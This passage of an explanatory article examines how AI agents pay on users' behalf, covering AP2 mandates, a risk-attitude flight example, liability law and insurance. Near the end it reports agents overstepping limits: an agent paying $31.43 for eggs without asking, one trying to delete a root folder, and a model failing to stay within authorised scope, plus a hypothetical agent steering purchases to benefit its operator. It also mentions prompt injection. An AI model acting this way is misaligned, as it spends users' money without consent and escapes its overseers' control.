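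Companies have begun to design ways to record such agreements. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, the second version came out on 28 April 2026 and lets agents pay while the user is away. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, describes such agents as deciding whether, when and how to pay, within rules set in advance.

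### From instruction to receipt

In AP2, a mandate is a digital document that the user signs. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the user is present, she sees the final purchase and signs for exactly that purchase. If she will be away, she signs "open" mandates that contain her limits, and the agent later completes them for a particular purchase.

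For the traveller, the steps in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* would be as follows:

1. She tells the agent what she wants, and it drafts the two open mandates.
2. A separate screen, which must run on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows her the drafts. She confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the screen signs them. Only this agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
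3. The agent finds a flight, and the airline signs an offer with the details and price.
4. The agent completes the mandates and signs them with its own digital key. Cryptographic links tie them to her limits and to the airline's offer, so a thief can't use them for another purchase.
5. Her digital wallet checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token.
6. The airline checks the purchase against her limits, and its payment processor checks the payment.
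7. The airline and the processor issue signed receipts.

She can limit the sellers, items, cards and payment dates, the size of each payment, and the total and frequency of repeated payments. AP2 defines the maximum payment in whole cents, so her $400 limit would be 40,000. But one example in the documentation gives this amount as 100.50, and the example of a total budget seems to be in dollars. A developer who confused dollars and cents could set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

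None of these limits concerns the chance of a bad result. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets developers define new limits, but each must come with a precise check that ordinary code can run.

After the traveller signs, the airline or wallet can bring her back into the transaction if it can't confirm that the purchase meets her limits. The first version of AP2 describes a user who wants two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. If three kinds of seat qualify, the merchant can ask the user to choose or sell the cheapest. Merchants may weigh the risk of losing a sale against the risk of returns and unhappy customers. An airline selling a tight connection therefore has little reason to interrupt the traveller.

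The signed mandates and receipts show what she authorised and what the agent bought. The first version also recorded, in ordinary language, how the agent understood her request. The current version defines no field for this, so a remark such as "I hate missing flights" might not be in the record.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop an attacker from hiding instructions in what an agent reads, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker. They argue that the user's limits keep the worst-case financial impact "strictly bounded" even if the agent chooses badly. This is true of a single payment if the wallet and airline do their checks. It is less certain if an agent tries to use one mandate twice, because AP2 allows but doesn't require wallets and processors to reject overlapping purchases. The limits also don't cap the losses that can follow from a permitted purchase.

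### Two flights under the same limit

Suppose the traveller's agent finds two flights. One costs $300 but has a tight connection, with a 10% chance of $500 in extra costs for a new ticket and a hotel. The other costs $380 and is direct, with a 1% chance of the same extra costs.

| | Connecting flight | Direct flight |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $300 | $380 |
| Average total cost | $350 | $385 |
| Worst total cost | $800 | $880 |
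| Value to a traveller with r(p) = p² | −$395 | −$389.95 |

A risk-neutral agent books the connection because it is $35 cheaper on average. For the cautious traveller, the connection is worth −800 + 0.81 × 500 = −$395 and the direct flight is worth −880 + 0.9801 × 500 = −$389.95, so she prefers the direct flight. Both tickets cost less than $400, so her limit doesn't help the agent choose between them.

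The mismatch does her little harm here, since by her standards the connection is only $5.05 worse. For a more cautious traveller with r(p) = p³, it would be about $41 worse.

She might try to protect herself by lowering the limit to $350, but that would exclude the direct flight and leave only the riskier connection. An agent told to minimise the worst possible cost would also choose the connection, because its worst case is $800, compared with $880 for the direct flight.

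### A rule, a question or a learned attitude

The traveller could add a rule requiring direct flights. Under AP2 she could list the flights she would accept, or a developer could define a minimum connection time, which the airline could check from the itinerary. A maximum chance of missing the connection would be harder to enforce, because everyone would have to agree on the source of the estimate, and the airline doing the checking would benefit from a low estimate.

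A rule can also give the wrong result when prices change. If the connection cost only $200, it would be worth −$295 to her, and a rule that required the direct flight would cost her about $95 by her own standards. A better rule would book the direct flight if it costs no more than $85 extra. That is roughly the most she would pay to reduce the chance of the extra costs from 10% to 1%, while a risk-neutral traveller would pay no more than $45. This rule works at any price but only for these odds, so in effect it records her attitude to risk for one kind of decision.

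The agent could instead tell her the prices and odds of both flights and ask her to choose. She would then apply her own attitude to risk, but the fare might be gone by the time she answered. AP2's mandates record the items, seller and price but not the odds, so the agent would have to supply those. Her signature wouldn't cover the odds unless a developer added them to the mandate.

Asking isn't always worth the interruption. Suppose the agent considers her equally likely to be risk-neutral or to have r(p) = p². Booking the connection without asking then has an expected cost to her of only about $2.50, by her own standards. If the second possibility is r(p) = p³ instead, the agent's best choice without asking is the direct flight, but the expected cost is $17.50, which could justify a short message. For a purchase a hundred times as large, even the smaller cost would be about $250, and the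 agent should ask.

The third remedy is for the agent to learn her attitude to risk from her past choices or her own description. It could then book the direct flight while she was asleep and adjust when prices changed. But it would also need good estimates of the odds. If it put the chance of the extra costs on the connection at 9% instead of 10%, it would value the connection at −$385.95 for her and book that instead. It could also mispredict her choices, as the agents in Ellis and Huang's experiment often did.

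A learned attitude is also hard for anyone else to check. If the agent books the connection, the airline's and wallet's checks will show only that the purchase complies with her mandate. For routine flights this may not matter much, because each mistake is small and she can correct the agent afterwards. For an expensive, non-refundable trip, she would do better to have the agent ask her before booking.

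### What developers tell agents to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agent working on its own to have an agreed scope. The scope covers which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including spending, and when it must pause for approval. The agent should also avoid irreversible side effects and tell the user about any significant ones.

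Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly tells Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. It advises special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also warns that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. A travel agent built on Claude could follow this advice by booking a refundable fare and then asking the traveller whether she wants to keep it.

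Neither document has a formula for choosing between the two flights. An agent could follow both documents and still have to decide whether a 10% chance of losing $500 is serious enough to mention.

If an agent asks for approval too often, people can start approving requests without reading them. Anthropic said in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its permission requests, which might mean that they had stopped reading them or that most of the requests were sensible. An earlier study by the company found that new users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. This works less well for purchases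 such as non-refundable tickets, which can't be undone the way a bad code change often can.

A 2013 study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt of more than 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings suggests that people don't ignore every warning. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, but fewer than a quarter of those about malicious software. The warnings differed in design and in how often they were false alarms, so the study can't show exactly what made people pay attention. But it suggests that an AI agent's requests for approval could still work if they were rare and usually concerned a real danger. The study didn't involve payments, so a test with real purchases would be more useful.

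### Who bears the loss

If the traveller misses her connection, she will normally pay the $500 herself, because payment law mainly protects people from payments they did not authorise. In the United States, a credit card holder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use. With a debit card, the limit is $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning it is missing, and can rise to $500 or more if she waits.

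The case is harder if the agent breaks her limit and spends, say, $600. Under the official commentary on the American debit card rules, a customer who lets somebody use her card is liable even if that person exceeds the authority she gave, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting payments from that person. The commentary is meant for cases involving relatives and colleagues, and how it applies to software is not settled. If it does apply, she may have a weaker claim than someone whose card was stolen.

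Under EU law, a customer who authorised a card payment without knowing the exact amount can sometimes reclaim it if it was more than she could reasonably have expected. This rule wouldn't help with the connection, because the ticket cost less than she expected.

AP2's records would help with the $600 purchase, because they would show that the wallet should have rejected it. The payment networks still decide who is liable, but the first version of AP2 includes a non-binding guide to the evidence in common disputes. If the agent picked the wrong item but the user approved the final purchase, the record contains her signature on it. If the agent bought something that violated her signed limits, the record shows the discrepancy. The connecting flight fits neither case, because she never saw the final purchase and it was within her limits.

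Contract law points the same way. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every American state has adopted, allows computer programs to form binding contracts even if no person reviewed what they did. Its official comments say that such a program is a tool and that whoever uses it is responsible for the results, although they also say that programs may one day be able to act autonomously. The Act lets a person undo some errors she makes when dealing with someone else's program, but it has no similar rule for a gamble her own program took.

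She may have a better complaint if the agent was disloyal. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, but the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. AP2's standard record would not include that offer, because it covers only the purchase the agent made. Nor would it show whether an agent booked the connection for a commission or because it was risk-neutral. A list of the options the agent rejected, with their prices and odds, would make it easier to tell.

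Regulators have so far concentrated on the duties of businesses that use agents. In December 2025 FINRA warned American brokers that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority that users intended. In a January 2026 framework, Singapore's government asked organisations to limit what agents can do and to require human approval at important points. In March 2026 Britain's competition regulator told businesses that they are as responsible for their AI agents' actions as for their employees' actions, even if another company built the agent. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, much as the Canadian tribunal refused to treat Air Canada's chatbot as a separate entity.

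These measures make it harder for a company to blame its software, but they don't compensate a traveller for a risk that her own mandate allowed. The EU's new product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, doesn't either. It treats software as a product but covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not a purely financial loss like her $500. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

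### Insuring what an agent does

In most current services, the user pays for the agent and bears any losses it causes, according to *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes an Agentic Risk Standard that would settle in advance who pays if a task fails. Two of the researchers work at t54.ai, a company that hosts the standard's software and so may have a commercial interest in the idea.

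The standard handles two kinds of task differently. If the user risks only the agent's fee, for example when she orders a slide presentation, a third party holds the fee in escrow until someone has verified the work. If the agent needs her money before anyone can check the result, as in trading, escrow of the fee isn't enough. She can buy cover from an underwriter, which estimates the risk, charges a premium and agrees to reimburse her for specified failures. The underwriter may also require the agent's provider to put up collateral, which gives the provider a reason to be careful because it forfeits the collateral if a covered failure occurs.

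Hua and colleagues place tax filing in the first group, arguing that the user can lose only the fee. But they also say that a mistake in a tax return can lead to penalties, audits and legal disputes. Escrow would return the user's fee but leave her to pay the penalty. The limit in the flight example has the same gap, since it covers the ticket but not what happens afterwards.

Insurance could close that gap if the policy explicitly covered the loss. Suppose an insurer offers to cover the cautious traveller's $500 loss if she misses the connection. The average payout is $50, and adding 20% for costs and profit makes the premium $60. The connecting flight now costs her $360 for certain, which she prefers to either flight without insurance. A risk-neutral traveller would also book the connection but skip the insurance, because the average cost without it is only $350. The agent can therefore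 book the same flight for both travellers and buy insurance only for the cautious one. She would still choose the insured connection over the direct flight at any premium below about $90.

A policy that covers only the agent's failures would not pay her, because the agent did what she had authorised. The proposed standard also aims to cover "misalignment", but she would find it difficult to prove that the agent had misjudged her attitude to risk. An assessor can compare a payment with a $400 limit, but any traveller who missed a connection could claim that she would have preferred the direct flight. To support that claim, she would need a record from before the booking, such as a rule about how much extra she would pay to fly direct.

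The standard leaves underwriters to price the risk. Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation with assumed risks and contract terms, so we don't yet know what real insurers would charge. If the premium were far above the average loss, cautious users would do better with an agent that avoided the risk. Insurance is also a poor substitute for matching the user's attitude to risk when money can't repair the loss, such as missing a sister's wedding.

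### Whether agents keep to the rules

All of this assumes the agent follows its instructions. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The user, a newspaper columnist, had asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find cheap eggs, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agent should have asked him before paying.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had built AI agents for users. The developers typically wrote an agent's rules into its prompt, the text that instructs the model. Eight worried that agents might break such rules, and one said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". Another said the company's security team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. The interviews covered a single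 company and don't show how often agents break rules.

Even a low failure rate matters for an agent that makes many purchases. If it follows its instructions on 99.5% of purchases and its failures are independent, it has a 63% chance of breaking them at least once in 200 purchases.

A spending limit is safer when it is enforced outside the agent. If the wallet blocks any payment above $400, the limit holds even when the agent ignores it. But a wallet can enforce only what it can check, such as the price and the seller. The agent itself has to apply instructions like "ask me before taking a serious risk" and "choose as I would", so they depend on the model following them. The developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed lacked reliable ways to test whether their controls worked. Many of these controls made agents safer by reducing their autonomy, even though that autonomy was much of the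 reason for building the agents.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to press reports. Disclosure would not have fixed the problem, because users who know that an agent may exceed its mandate still can't tell when it will. Instructing the model to share the user's attitude to risk would not have fixed it either, because the model might not follow that instruction. Before offering either safeguard, a developer needs to test how often the agent breaks its limits, including on long tasks and when breaking them would help it finish the job.
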